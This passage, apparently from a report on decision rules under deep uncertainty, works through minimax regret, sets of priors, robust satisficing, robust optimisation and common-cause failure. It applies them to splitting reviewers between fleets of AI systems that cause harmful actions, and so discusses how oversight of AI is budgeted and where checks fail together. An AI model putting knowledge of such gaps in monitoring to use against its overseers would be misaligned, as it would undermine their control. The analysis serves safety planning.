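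Losses that nobody can prevent also distort the choice. Suppose fleet B fails rarely only if it passes its hard jobs to a third fleet, which then causes 50 incidents a month that no review could stop. The worst case is now the one in which fleet B is safe, so a planner following the rule sends fleet B only two teams. But the 50 extra incidents occur under every split, so they give the company no reason to prefer one split to another.

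### Minimising the largest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging each plan against what was achievable. The planner first computes the regret of each plan in each scenario, and then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

*R*(*c*, *s*) = *L*(*c*, *s*) − the smallest loss any plan achieves in *s*

minimise over *c*: the largest *R*(*c*, *s*) over all scenarios *s*

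The 50 unpreventable incidents cancel out of this calculation. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the even split, which never leads to more than 5 incidents a month above the best split. Putting two teams on A and four on B is only slightly worse, with a largest regret of 5.63. The gap is much wider in proportional terms. The even split never leads to more than 1.25 times the lowest possible number of incidents, while each of the other two splits can lead to 2.125 times that number. Computer scientists call this worst-case ratio the competitive ratio.

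The case for minimax regret is that a plan with small maximum regret is close to the best in every scenario, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains. The rule also needs no prior and uses data. Suppose the company checks 1,000 of fleet B's actions and its checkers notice every failure. It sends two teams to B if they find no failures, three if they find one to four, and four if they find five or more. Under this policy, the largest average regret falls from 5 incidents a month to about 0.5. Theorists have disputed whether minimax regret can also lead planners to ignore data, but *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* concludes from recent results that the danger is greater for the worst-case rule.

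Much of this work comes from medicine, where regret offers an alternative to the usual significance test. Under that test, doctors keep the old treatment unless a trial gives strong evidence that the new one differs. This guards more strictly against adopting a useless treatment than against missing a good one. A regret criterion weights each mistake by the harm it does. A company that moved reviewers only after a statistically significant result would have the same bias towards its current allocation.

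Minimax regret also leads to a mix of two plans whenever either could turn out better and the planner may mix them, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows. The company could use the even split on three days out of five, and put two teams on A and four on B on the other days. Its regret would then never exceed 3 incidents a month, compared with up to 5 for the even split alone.

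The best-known objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose a contractor offers to review both fleets and promises exactly 18 incidents a month, however many harmful actions fleet B produces. If fleet B produces 160, this offer lowers the best achievable result from 20 incidents to 18 and changes the regrets calculated from it.

| Plan | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after the offer |
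|---|---|---|
| 4/2 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| 3/3 | **5** | 7 |
| 2/4 | 5.63 | **5.63** |
| Contractor | – | 13 |

The company turns the contractor down but still moves a team from A to B. This breaks a condition in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) that a new option should not change the choice unless it is itself chosen. The slides conclude that every rule has failings and favour assigning equal probabilities, the approach that gave fleet B a fourth team when someone relabelled a scenario.

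Defenders can partially answer this objection by pointing out that when minimax regret picks a single plan, no other plan dominates it, because a dominating plan would have a largest regret at least as small. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this kind of reversal as a sign that the chooser perceives ambiguity, which explains the behaviour but doesn't show that it is wise. In practice, a manager who wants more reviewers on fleet B could manipulate the choice by adding an option that everyone will reject. An organisation that uses the rule should therefore settle its list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

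### Working with several priors

Planners often know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. The company gives the scenarios 50, 30 and 20 percent and the auditor gives them 20, 30 and 50, and a planner might regard both as reasonable. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this case, maxmin expected utility. It computes each plan's average under every prior in a set *P* and judges the plan by the worst of those averages:

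minimise over *c*: the largest Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*c*, *s*) over all priors *p* in *P*

This rule is the same as ordinary averaging when the set contains one prior, and the same as the worst-case rule when it contains every possible prior. The main argument for it is that the planner can choose a position between the two that reflects how much is known.

| Teams on A / teams on B | Company's average incidents | Auditor's average incidents | Worse of the two |
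|---|---|---|---|
| 4/2 | 14.75 | 26 | 26 |
| 3/3 | 11.13 | 16.75 | 16.75 |
| 2/4 | 13.06 | 15.88 | **15.88** |

The rule picks the auditor's split of two teams on A and four on B. Because incidents rise with fleet B's failures under every split, the worst average always comes from the most pessimistic prior. The choice would stay the same even if a hundred more experts sided with the company. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives extreme priors too much power. A looser rule in the same literature permits any plan that is best on at least one prior. Here it permits both the even split and the auditor's, so it does not settle the dispute.

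Manski describes a variant that applies regret to the set of priors. The planner averages each plan's regrets under each prior and picks the plan whose largest average is smallest. The even split has an average regret of 1.63 under the company's prior and 2.75 under the auditor's. Putting two teams on A and four on B gives averages of 3.56 and 1.88. The planner therefore picks the even split, which has a small average regret under each side's own prior.

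Sets of priors can also stop a planner from learning. After the check found 2 failures in 1,000 actions, the company and the auditor both moved to averages that support the even split. But if the set includes someone who is certain that fleet B produces 160, no evidence will change that person's mind, and a planner using maxmin expected utility will keep following them. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) addresses this problem by giving each prior a weight and multiplying its expected regrets by that weight. If the weights depend on how well each prior predicted the data, that person soon has little influence on the choice. Two failures had about a 1 percent chance if fleet B produces 160 and a 27 percent chance if it produces 40, so someone certain of 160 would get about one twenty-fifth the weight of someone certain of 40.

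### Looking for a plan that is good enough

Robust satisficing drops the search for the best plan. The planner sets a tolerance *t*, the most harm that is acceptable, and picks the plan that stays within it across the widest range of scenarios:

maximise over *c*: the size of the set of scenarios in which *L*(*c*, *s*) ≤ *t*

*What Makes A Good Decision?* argues that when nobody can give meaningful probabilities, trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive, and planners do better to ask what outcome is good enough. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND favour similar criteria under deep uncertainty, recommending plans that do reasonably well across many plausible futures.

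With a tolerance of 12 incidents a month, the even split is acceptable in two of the three scenarios and the other two splits in only one, so the company chooses the even split. With a tolerance of 20, putting two teams on A and four on B is acceptable in all three scenarios, so the company chooses that split. The same happens if fleet B's harmful actions can take any value.

| Teams on A / teams on B | Stays within 12 incidents if B produces up to | Stays within 20 incidents if B produces up to |
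|---|---|---|
| 4/2 | 38 | 70 |
| 3/3 | **56** | 120 |
| 2/4 | 32 | **160** |

The rule's choice changes at a tolerance of 15 incidents, so the rule cannot help a company that does not know whether it would accept 12 or 20. But a tolerance is often easier to justify than a probability. If the staff who repair the damage can handle 12 incidents a month, the company has a reason to set its tolerance at 12, even if it knows nothing about fleet B.

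RAND usually judges a plan by its regret, and calls it robust if the regret is small over a wide range of futures. One RAND study used this method to compare carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of parameters. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no account of how small the regret has to be, and presume that decision-makers set the limit themselves.

Supporters of robust satisficing would prefer a fixed limit on harm, and they defend it by comparing scenarios, or priors, to voters. An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, picks the plan that is best on the largest share of priors. This works like an election in which each voter names one favourite, so similar options can lose by splitting their support. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two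 versions and its supporters split equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most of the 60 percent would back both versions and one of them would win. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting because it counts every plan that keeps harm within the limit under a given prior, not only the best one.

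The comparison supports only a fixed limit on incidents, not a limit on regret. The contractor's offer cannot change whether the even split keeps incidents below 12. But if the company instead accepted any plan with a regret of up to 5, the even split would pass in every scenario before the offer and fail at 160 afterwards. RAND's researchers defend regret because decision-makers do not want to look foolish later when their choice is compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If nothing could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, every plan would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. A laboratory worried about losing control of its models has the same reason to prefer a fixed limit.

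A good-enough standard can also approve a needlessly bad plan. With a tolerance of 25, the plan with one team on A and five on B passes in all three scenarios, even though moving a team from B to A would reduce incidents in each. Mogensen and Thorstad address this by using robust satisficing as a first filter, then choosing among the plans that pass on other grounds, such as dominance.

A rule that favors the plan acceptable in more scenarios may still rely on probabilities. Someone has to decide how much each scenario counts, and counting them equally looks like giving them equal probabilities. Comparing plans across priors instead of scenarios does not obviously help. According to an argument that goes back to Savage, a planner who gives the company's prior and the auditor's equal chances of being right has in effect adopted their average, a single prior of 35, 30 and 35 percent.

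Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if the evidence supports only a vague opinion, no single prior in the set is correct, so measuring the set does not mean assigning each prior a chance of being true. They doubt that everyone will find this persuasive. RAND's researchers often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The argument also fails for scenarios, because exactly one scenario is true.

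The fleet example shows when a planner can avoid the problem. At a tolerance of 12, the even split is acceptable at every value of *B* where any other split is, so it covers the widest range however anyone weights the values. This stops being true when a second parameter is uncertain, such as how many failures each team catches. One plan may then work better with a bad fleet and another with weak reviewers, and the company has to decide which possibility counts for more.

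Evidence from practice cannot yet settle whether robust satisficing works. Lempert and colleagues have said that its benefits need empirical testing, but studies so far have examined how people use and perceive RAND's tools. It is meant partly for policies whose effects unfold over decades, so nobody has seen the long-run results. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore argue from principle and reach no firm conclusion. They note that even if approval voting beats choosing a single favourite, some other voting method that needs no tolerance might beat both.

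### Do consistent planners have probabilities anyway?

Bayesians have a more general reply to all these alternatives. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, even if they say they have none. In the two-fleet example, a company that chooses the even split acts as if it expected fleet B to produce between 20 and 80 harmful actions on average, and one that gives B four teams acts as if it expected between 80 and 320. Bayesians argue that if the choice implies a forecast anyway, it is better to state the forecast and let others criticise it.

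This is good advice for checking a plan. A manager who learns that a proposed split makes sense only if fleet B averages at least 80 harmful actions can ask whether anyone believes that. It is a weaker argument against the other rules, because they violate some of the theorem's consistency conditions. The company that used minimax regret chose the even split before the contractor's offer and gave fleet B four teams after it. The only single forecast that explains both choices is an average of exactly 80. A Bayesian concludes that the company made a mistake, while someone who shares Stoye's view attributes the choices to ambiguity. The theorem cannot be used to settle this disagreement, because it assumes the disputed condition.

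*Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2022) proves comparable theorems for three rules other than expected utility: the worst-case rule, minimax regret and the competitive ratio. Choices that satisfy a different set of conditions can therefore be described as if the planner were guarding against the worst case. Which rule should guide a planner depends on which conditions the planner ought to accept, and the two sides disagree about those conditions.

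A planner who accepts all of Savage's conditions learns that some probabilities fit, but not which ones. The company and the auditor can both be consistent and still disagree about the fourth team. Consistency is useful in an organisation that makes many connected decisions, because it stops one department's plan from undoing another's, but it does not replace the missing evidence about fleet B.

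### Deciding what goes in the table

Every rule described so far starts from a finished table of plans and scenarios. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that decision theorists have concentrated on how to choose from such a table and neglected how to draw it up. Applied researchers' methods, by contrast, often contain no clear decision rule but give detailed advice on which plans to consider and how to divide up the possible futures.

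One approach is to start from a plan and a goal instead of a forecast. Helgeson's example is a study of the water supply around Boston. The researchers took the existing reservoirs and a goal of meeting demand in full with 95 percent reliability, then worked out which combinations of warming and rainfall would make the system miss that goal. This sorted the possible climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough, and climate scientists only had to judge how likely each group was.

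The company could do the same with the even split and its tolerance of 12 incidents. The split exceeds that tolerance if fleet B produces more than 56 harmful actions a month, a failure rate of 0.28 percent. Testers then only have to find out whether the actual rate is above that.

The simplification hides some differences that matter. "Above 0.28 percent" covers both a month with 13 incidents and one with 85. The dividing line also depends on the plan. It is 0.28 percent for the even split but would be 0.16 percent with two teams on A and four on B, so a table built around the company's current plan may not treat the alternatives fairly. Applied researchers respond by redrawing the table around several plans in turn. Helgeson points out that this is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption in decision theory that deliberation should end in one definitive description of the problem. The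 description can also affect which plans come out best. In a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam, even subtle changes to how researchers defined their goals led to significantly different sets of best plans.

The planner can also add better plans to the table. So far the company has treated fleet B's workload as fixed. If it ran fleet B at a quarter of its normal volume until testers had measured the failure rate, the even split would lead to 5.3, 6.3 or 10 incidents a month in the three scenarios. All three are within the tolerance of 12, whereas no split at full volume stays within it in all three scenarios. The company and the auditor could then agree on a plan without agreeing on the probabilities, provided the company could do without three quarters of fleet B's work during testing.

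Helgeson suggests that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in structuring the decision. He infers this from where applied researchers put their effort, which is not direct evidence that the effort improves decisions. The fleet example partly supports his view, since the main rules' allocations differ by one or two teams, while cutting fleet B's volume reduces the worst outcome under the even split from 25 incidents a month to 10.

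## How does robust optimisation turn unknown parameters into a plan?

A table works for the two fleets because the company has only seven splits to compare and one unknown number. With a hundred AI systems, each needing an uncertain amount of review, nobody could list every combination. Robust optimisation replaces the list of scenarios with an uncertainty set, a collection of parameter values against which the plan must hold. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give the general form:

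minimise over *x*: cost(*x*)

subject to: *f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 for every *u* in *U*

Here *x* is the plan, *u* is the unknown parameters and *U* is the uncertainty set. The requirement *f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 might be that the review hours needed never exceed the hours booked. If the cost is also uncertain, the planner adds a cost ceiling as an extra variable and finds the lowest ceiling that keeps the cost at or below it for every *u* in *U*. This is the worst-case rule, restricted to a set that the planner chooses. The same method works with regret in place of cost.

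### Five systems and a limited number of surprises

Suppose a manager books review hours each month for five AI systems. Each system normally needs 10 hours, but the first may need up to 5 hours more, and the others up to 4, 3, 2 and 1 more. The manager would book 50 hours if planning for no overruns, and 65 if planning for every system to overrun in full.

The second plan uses a box set, in which each parameter can take any value in its range whatever the others do. Full overruns on all five systems at once may be very unlikely, and in 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budgeted set that leaves such combinations out. The planner picks a number Γ (gamma), and the plan must hold whenever at most Γ parameters move away from their normal values. The reserve it needs is the protection term:

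protection = the largest total overrun that any Γ systems can produce

To cover overruns on any two systems, the manager plans for the worst pair, the first two, which adds 5 + 4 = 9 hours, and so books 59 hours. This also covers overruns on three or more systems if they total no more than nine hours.

Bertsimas and Sim also put a limit on how often such a plan can fail. With *n* uncertain parameters,

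chance of running short ≤ e^(−Γ²/2*n*)

The table compares this bound with the actual chance in one simple case, where each system is equally likely to need 10 hours plus all of its extra time or 10 hours minus the same amount.

| Surprises planned for (Γ) | Hours booked | Extra cost | Bound on the chance of running short | Actual chance in the simple case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
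| 1 | 55 | 10% | 90% | 22% |
| 2 | 59 | 18% | 67% | 9% |
| 3 | 62 | 24% | 41% | 6% |
| 4 | 64 | 28% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | 65 | 30% | 8% | 0% |

For five systems, the bound is too loose to be very useful. It puts the chance of failure at up to 8 percent even for the 65-hour plan, which cannot fail if the ranges are right. The bound is more useful with more systems, because the Γ needed for a given level of protection grows only with the square root of *n*. Keeping the bound below 5 percent requires a Γ of 25 for 100 systems and 245 for 10,000. In the larger case, that is about one system in forty.

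The bound assumes that each parameter stays within its stated range, varies symmetrically around its normal value, and varies independently of the others. It doesn't otherwise depend on how the values are distributed, which is why it appeals to planners with little data.

Review times could easily break the second assumption. If each system takes at least 10 hours and has an even chance of a full overrun, 59 hours will be too few 31 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in the symmetric case. The third assumption fails if one model update makes all five systems harder to review, because the reviews would then tend to overrun together.

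### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

A third kind of set, the ellipsoid, has curved edges and allows every parameter to move a little at once but not all of them to reach their extremes together. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, among others, studied these sets in the late 1990s. The planner writes each overrun as a share of its maximum and requires the squares of these shares to add up to no more than Ω² (omega squared). If *d* is a system's maximum overrun, the protection term is Ω times the square root of the sum of *d*² over all systems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that the chance of failure is then at most e^(−Ω²/2), provided the deviations are independent and bounded, each with an average of zero.

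To compare the three sets, suppose the company has twenty groups of five systems like the manager's. These 100 systems normally need 1,000 hours.

| Set | What the plan must survive | Hours booked | Bound on the chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Full overruns on all 100 systems | 1,300 | 0% |
| Budgeted, Γ = 25 | Full overruns on any 25 systems | 1,120 | 4.4% |
| Ellipsoidal, Ω = 2.5 | Moderate overruns on many systems at once | 1,083 | 4.4% |

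The plan based on the ellipsoid needs fewer resources here because a plan based on the budgeted set must cover the case where the surprises fall on the systems with the largest possible overruns. The budgeted set is easier to explain to a manager, though, and easier to compute with, because it keeps a linear problem linear, whereas an ellipsoid introduces square roots that make the problem harder to solve.

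It is not obvious that the budgeted problem should be easy, since there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 systems out of 100. When the work per system is fixed, the planner can simply add up the 25 largest overruns. When the plan itself decides how much work each system does, the list of largest overruns changes with the plan. The way round this is to put a price *z* on each surprise:

protection = the smallest value, over all *z* ≥ 0, of Γ*z* + the sum of every overrun's excess above *z*

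For the manager's five systems and two surprises, a threshold of 3 hours gives 2 × 3 + (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 9 hours, the correct amount of protection. A poorly chosen threshold can only overstate the protection needed, so a computer can search for the best threshold and the best plan together.

A similar method works when each decision is a yes or no, such as whether to audit a system. Bertsimas and colleagues report that a planner with 100 uncertain costs has to solve at most 101 ordinary problems. A short list of scenarios can be harder to handle than a budgeted set. Finding the path through a network with the smallest worst-case length is intractable even with only two scenarios. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) attributes the popularity of budgeted sets to their ease of computation and their probability bounds.

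### The price of robustness

The extra resources needed for protection are called the price of robustness. For the five systems, it is 9 hours to cover two surprises and 15 to cover five. The real loss is whatever the reviewers could have caught elsewhere in that time. Because the largest overruns come first, each further surprise takes fewer hours to cover than the one before, and going from two surprises to five adds only 6 hours.

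The size of the reserve also depends on whether the systems can share it. The 59-hour plan works only if the nine spare hours can go to whichever systems overrun. If each system has its own reviewer who cannot help with the others, every reviewer has to reserve time for a full overrun, because any of the five systems might be among the two that overrun. This brings the total back to 65 hours. Even if the manager were sure that only one system would overrun, separate reserves would take 15 hours, while a shared one would take 5. A shared reserve requires reviewers who understand several systems and someone who can reassign them during the month.

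An experiment with investments suggests that robust plans can protect against errors in the data with little loss of performance. Bertsimas and colleagues used 300 months of returns on ten assets to look for portfolios with a high expected return and a small chance of losing money. Solving eight versions exactly, treating the past returns as the true distribution, took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took less than ten minutes. On the original data, the exact portfolios had a lower chance of loss than the best robust ones, but by at most 2 to 3 percent.

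They then changed each return at random by up to 1 percent. The chance of loss for the exact portfolios rose by as much as 5 to 6 percent. With changes of up to 2 percent, at least one robust method beat the exact portfolios every time. Portfolios built with the budgeted set had looked too cautious at first, but their results barely changed. This was a single random trial, although the researchers describe such results as typical.

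### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A planner who trusts a probability distribution can use it directly. A chance constraint allows the plan to fail, but only rarely:

probability that *f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − ε

Suppose records show that each of the five systems has an independent 20 percent chance of overrunning in full and otherwise takes 10 hours. If the manager accepts running short in 5 percent of months, 58 hours are slightly too few and 59 are enough. With 59 hours, the chance of running short is 2.7 percent. The plan for two surprises also sets aside 59 hours, but the guarantee now depends on the 20 percent being right.

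A chance constraint does not account for how badly the plan fails. Suppose one of the systems also has a crisis in one month out of a hundred and then needs 100 more hours. With 59 hours, the manager would run short in 3.7 percent of months, which still meets the 5 percent limit, even though the shortage in the crisis months would be very large.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging over the worst cases. At the 95 percent level, it is the average number of hours needed in the worst 5 percent of months. Without the crises, that average is 60.1 hours, so a manager who books enough hours to cover it needs about one hour more than the chance constraint requires. With the crises, the average rises to about 79 hours.

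CVaR is usually easier to compute with than a chance constraint, and robust optimisation can limit it. One of the sets in the investment experiment consisted of averages of past returns, including averages over the worst months. Requiring a plan to hold for every value in that set limits the plan's CVaR. However, CVaR depends on the rarest events, about which a planner has the least data. If crises came once in two hundred months instead of once in a hundred, the manager's figure would fall by almost 10 hours, and the manager could not tell from several years of records which rate was correct.

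### Planning for every distribution near an estimate

Distributionally robust optimisation treats the probability distribution of the unknown parameters as uncertain. The planner starts with an estimated distribution, defines a set of distributions around it, and picks the plan whose worst-case average loss across that set is lowest. This is the maxmin expected utility rule with a particular set of priors.

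A common choice of set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance *r* of the estimated distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

This distance measures how much the company and its auditor disagree over fleet B. Turning the company's prior into the auditor's means moving 30 percent of the probability from 10 harmful actions a month to 160, so the distance is 0.3 × 150 = 45.

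The worst distribution in the ball has the highest average, which is the company's 49 plus the radius. The even split stays best until the average reaches 80, so the company can keep it for any radius up to 31. At a radius of 45, which includes the auditor's prior, fleet B gets a fourth team. The company and the auditor can now argue about whether the company's estimate could be off by more than 31 harmful actions a month. A sample of fleet B's actions could help settle that.

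The guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies inside the ball. Data can justify a small radius when few parameters are uncertain, but the amount needed grows quickly with their number. With ten uncertain parameters, the planner needs roughly a thousand times as many observations to justify halving the radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) points out that if conditions change after the data are collected, the radius must also be large enough to include the new distribution.

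That work studies an alternative that needs no radius. The planner instead sets, and has to justify, a target for the average loss, then picks the plan whose excess over the target grows most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the estimate. With a target of 12 incidents a month, only the even split meets the target under the company's prior. With a target of 14, putting two teams on A and four on B also meets it, and the company picks that split because its losses grow more slowly than the even split's.

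Several engineers have applied distributionally robust methods to the infrastructure that AI runs on. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) controls cooling when workloads are hard to predict. It combines a Wasserstein ball with a CVaR limit on overheating, and shrinks the ball when conditions are stable so that the data centre can adjust its electricity use more freely. In simulations it almost eliminated overheating, even during extreme spikes in workload. *3D-Learning* (2026) predicts demand for language models so that operators can decide in advance how much computing capacity to provide.

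*Risk-Averse Power System Resilience Planning Under AI Data Center Demand Growth* (Sharaf K., 2026) planned where to place batteries and mobile generators before power cuts and how to use them afterwards. The scenarios combined electricity demand from AI data centers, broken power lines and repair times. The plans reduced the energy shortfall on a standard test network.

None of the three studies allocates reviewers, tests or audits. Their methods would carry over, but it would be harder to tell whether the uncertainty set was too small. A data centre operator can soon see this because temperature and electricity demand are measured continuously, whereas a company may never learn about the harmful actions its reviewers missed.

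### Sampling scenarios

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, offered a way to avoid describing the set at all. In their scenario approach, the planner draws *N* random scenarios, finds the best plan that meets the requirements in all of them, and relies on a theorem about how often that plan will fail in scenarios nobody drew. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the number needed:

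*N* ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + *d*)

Here ε is the share of new scenarios in which the plan may fail, and *d* is the number of decision variables. β is the chance that the sampled scenarios are so unrepresentative that the plan fails in more than a share ε of new ones.

Suppose the company is unsure how many harmful actions each fleet produces and what share of them a team stops. It has to choose the hours of review for fleet A, the hours for fleet B, and a ceiling on incidents that it wants to make as low as possible. The ceiling counts as a variable, so *d* is 3. With ε = 0.05 and β = one in a million,

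*N* ≥ 40 × (13.82 + 3) = 672.6

The company therefore draws 673 scenarios and finds the split with the lowest ceiling on incidents that holds in all of them. Barring a one-in-a-million bad draw, incidents will exceed that ceiling in at most 5 percent of new scenarios from the same distribution. The formula is simple but requires more scenarios than necessary. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti proved a tighter condition, under which 374 are enough.

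The number of uncertain parameters does not appear in the formula, so a model with 17 unknowns needs no more scenarios than a model with one. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra scenarios, since reducing β from one in a million to one in a trillion raises *N* only from 673 to 1,226. Making failures rarer requires many more, because *N* grows in proportion to 1/ε. A plan that may fail in only one scenario in a million needs about 34 million scenarios, which is more than an incident log could supply, though a simulator might be able to produce them.

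Campi and colleagues tested the method on a device that cancels noise in a system whose properties are only partly known. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and found the settings that kept the noise lowest in the worst of them. On the version that engineers would normally have assumed, these robust settings did somewhat worse than the standard settings, which were designed for that version alone. On another version, the standard settings let through more noise than the maximum guaranteed with the robust ones.

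The theorem requires the problem to be convex, which here means that a mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Review hours satisfy this, but whole teams do not, because a mixture of two plans could require a fraction of a team. Later work relaxes this condition. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a framework in which it is enough that the plan does not depend on the order of the scenarios and changes if and only if a new scenario breaks it.

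The planner then computes the bound after choosing the plan, using the smallest number of scenarios that would have produced the same plan on their own. If a few are enough, the plan is unlikely to be a product of chance and the bound is tight. Carè and colleagues extend this method to requirements the planner did not use to choose the plan. For example, a company that planned for at most 12 incidents could use the same scenarios to bound how often it would have more than 10.

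All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the scenarios. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes the approach as a randomised way of solving problems with chance constraints. Like those problems, it needs a distribution, but the planner only has to be able to sample from it. Campi and colleagues accept that the distribution may express how much importance the planner gives to each possibility rather than how often it occurs. The 5 percent is then a share of importance, and the company cannot read it as one month in twenty.

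Under deep uncertainty, planners may have no distribution that everybody accepts. The company and the auditor can partly solve this by drawing 673 scenarios each and looking for a plan that holds in all 1,346. The 5 percent limit then applies under either side's distribution, and under any weighted average of the two. It does not apply if both are wrong. For example, if an update to fleet B makes the situations where the plan fails ten times as common, a 5 percent chance of failure rises to 50 percent.

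*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this kind of failure in systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right. When requests that the system was not built to handle rose to 30 percent of the test traffic, only 75.3 percent of an unadjusted system's answers were correct. Correcting exactly for the new mix restored this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

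Changing which answers were correct, while the requests stayed the same, did more damage. After a 10 percent change of this kind, the system answered nothing, even when recalibrated on fresh labelled data. Monitoring was slow to detect such changes, and 2,000 checks caught a 2.5 percent change only 11.3 percent of the time. A company relying on a scenario guarantee would have the same difficulty noticing that the guarantee no longer held.

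### How large should the set be?

The usual objection to robust optimisation is that an uncertainty set large enough to be safe produces a plan too cautious to use. The worst-case plan that sent all six review teams to fleet B was an extreme example. In *Variable Robustness Control*, Campi and Garatti (2010) agree that guarding against every possibility often leads to poor designs. They suggest that accepting a 99 percent guarantee instead of 100 percent may significantly improve performance.

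A planner who has data can use it to set the size of the range. For example, finding 20 failures in 10,000 of fleet B's actions would narrow the range to about 24 to 62 harmful actions a month. The even split is best throughout that range, so the company loses nothing by guarding against the worst value in it.

A planner with a set tolerance for failure can use a probability bound to choose Γ, the number of surprises to plan for. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) takes this approach to matching kidney donors with patients, where some planned transplants may not go ahead. It picks the smallest Γ that keeps the bound on the probability of failure below the tolerated level, and if no Γ does, it protects against every surprise. With this method, the manager with five systems and a 5 percent tolerance would book all 65 hours, while a company with 100 systems would plan for 25 surprises.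 The method relies on the bound's assumption that surprises are independent.

The exact size of the uncertainty set often makes no difference to the plan. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems the plan stops changing once Γ passes a certain threshold. The fleet example also has wide ranges of sizes over which the plan stays the same. If fleet B may produce anything up to some maximum, the split that does best in the worst case is two teams on A and four on B for every maximum between 80 and 320. Two people who put the maximum at 100 and 300 would therefore choose the same split. A planner can find such ranges by solving the problem for many sizes and noting where the plan changes and how much each step worsens the objective.

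These methods answer the objection for common failures, where a planner can count cases or test a tolerance. A laboratory dividing its compute has no comparable way to choose the size of an uncertainty set for the hazard, because even three years without a catastrophe are consistent with any value up to about 8 percent a month. Covering this whole range may require far more safety research than the laboratory would accept, and any smaller set depends on someone's judgement about which values to leave out.

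## What changes when the unknown parameters depend on one another?

The fleet table varied only one unknown number, and the probability bounds for budgeted and ellipsoidal sets assume that the parameters vary independently. In practice, one cause often moves several parameters at once. A plan that is safe against a bad value of any single parameter can still fail when several parameters have bad values at once.

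### How one cause moves several parameters

Greater capability can change every factor in the incident formula. People give a stronger model more work. Its failure rate may fall because it makes fewer slips, or rise because it gets harder tasks. Reviewers may miss more of its failures, since its work is harder to follow.

Suppose fleet B causes 5 incidents a month, and the company installs a stronger model that halves the failure rate. If the company updates only the failure rate in its forecast, it will expect 2.5 incidents a month. But if staff also give the new model four times as much work, and reviewers miss twice as large a share of its failures, there will actually be 20.

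Dependence also matters when the planner has only probabilities. Suppose three teams review fleet B, which is equally likely to produce 10 or 160 harmful actions a month. Each team is equally likely to let through 50 or 75 percent of the harmful actions that reach it.

| Incidents a month from fleet B | Teams let through 50% | Teams let through 75% |
|---|---|---|
| B produces 10 | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| B produces 160 | 20 | 67.5 |

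If the two unknowns are independent, the four outcomes are equally likely and the company should expect 23.2 incidents a month. If the high failure rate always comes with weak review, the only possible outcomes are 1.25 and 67.5 incidents a month, and the average rises to 34.4. Each individual value has the same probability in both cases, so checking the two estimates separately would not reveal the difference.

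Even the figure of 23.2 includes some dependence, because it is based on the three teams being either all strong or all weak. If each team's skill varied independently, the average would be 20.8.

The best split can change too. With 160 harmful actions and teams that let through half, the company does best with two teams on A and four on B. If the teams on B let through 75 percent, the best split is one on A and five on B, which results in 58.0 incidents, compared with 60.6 for two and four. Weak teams leave more for the next team to find, so a fifth team on B stops 12.7 harmful actions, while a second team on A stops 10.

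Moving that team prevents fewer than three incidents a month, which is small compared with the forecast error. A company that kept four teams on B and expected 20 incidents would have three times that number. Keeping two teams on A and four on B gives the lowest average whether or not the unknowns are linked, though the link raises that average from 26.1 to 35.6 for both fleets together. In this example, dependence mostly changes how much harm the company should prepare for, and only sometimes changes where the reviewers should go.

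### Common-cause failure

Checks can depend on one another in the same way. If two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1 percent of the time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and they have a simple way to estimate the damage. In the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, a share β of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats every check, and the rest are independent. If each check misses a share *q*, then

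share that *n* checks all miss = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*

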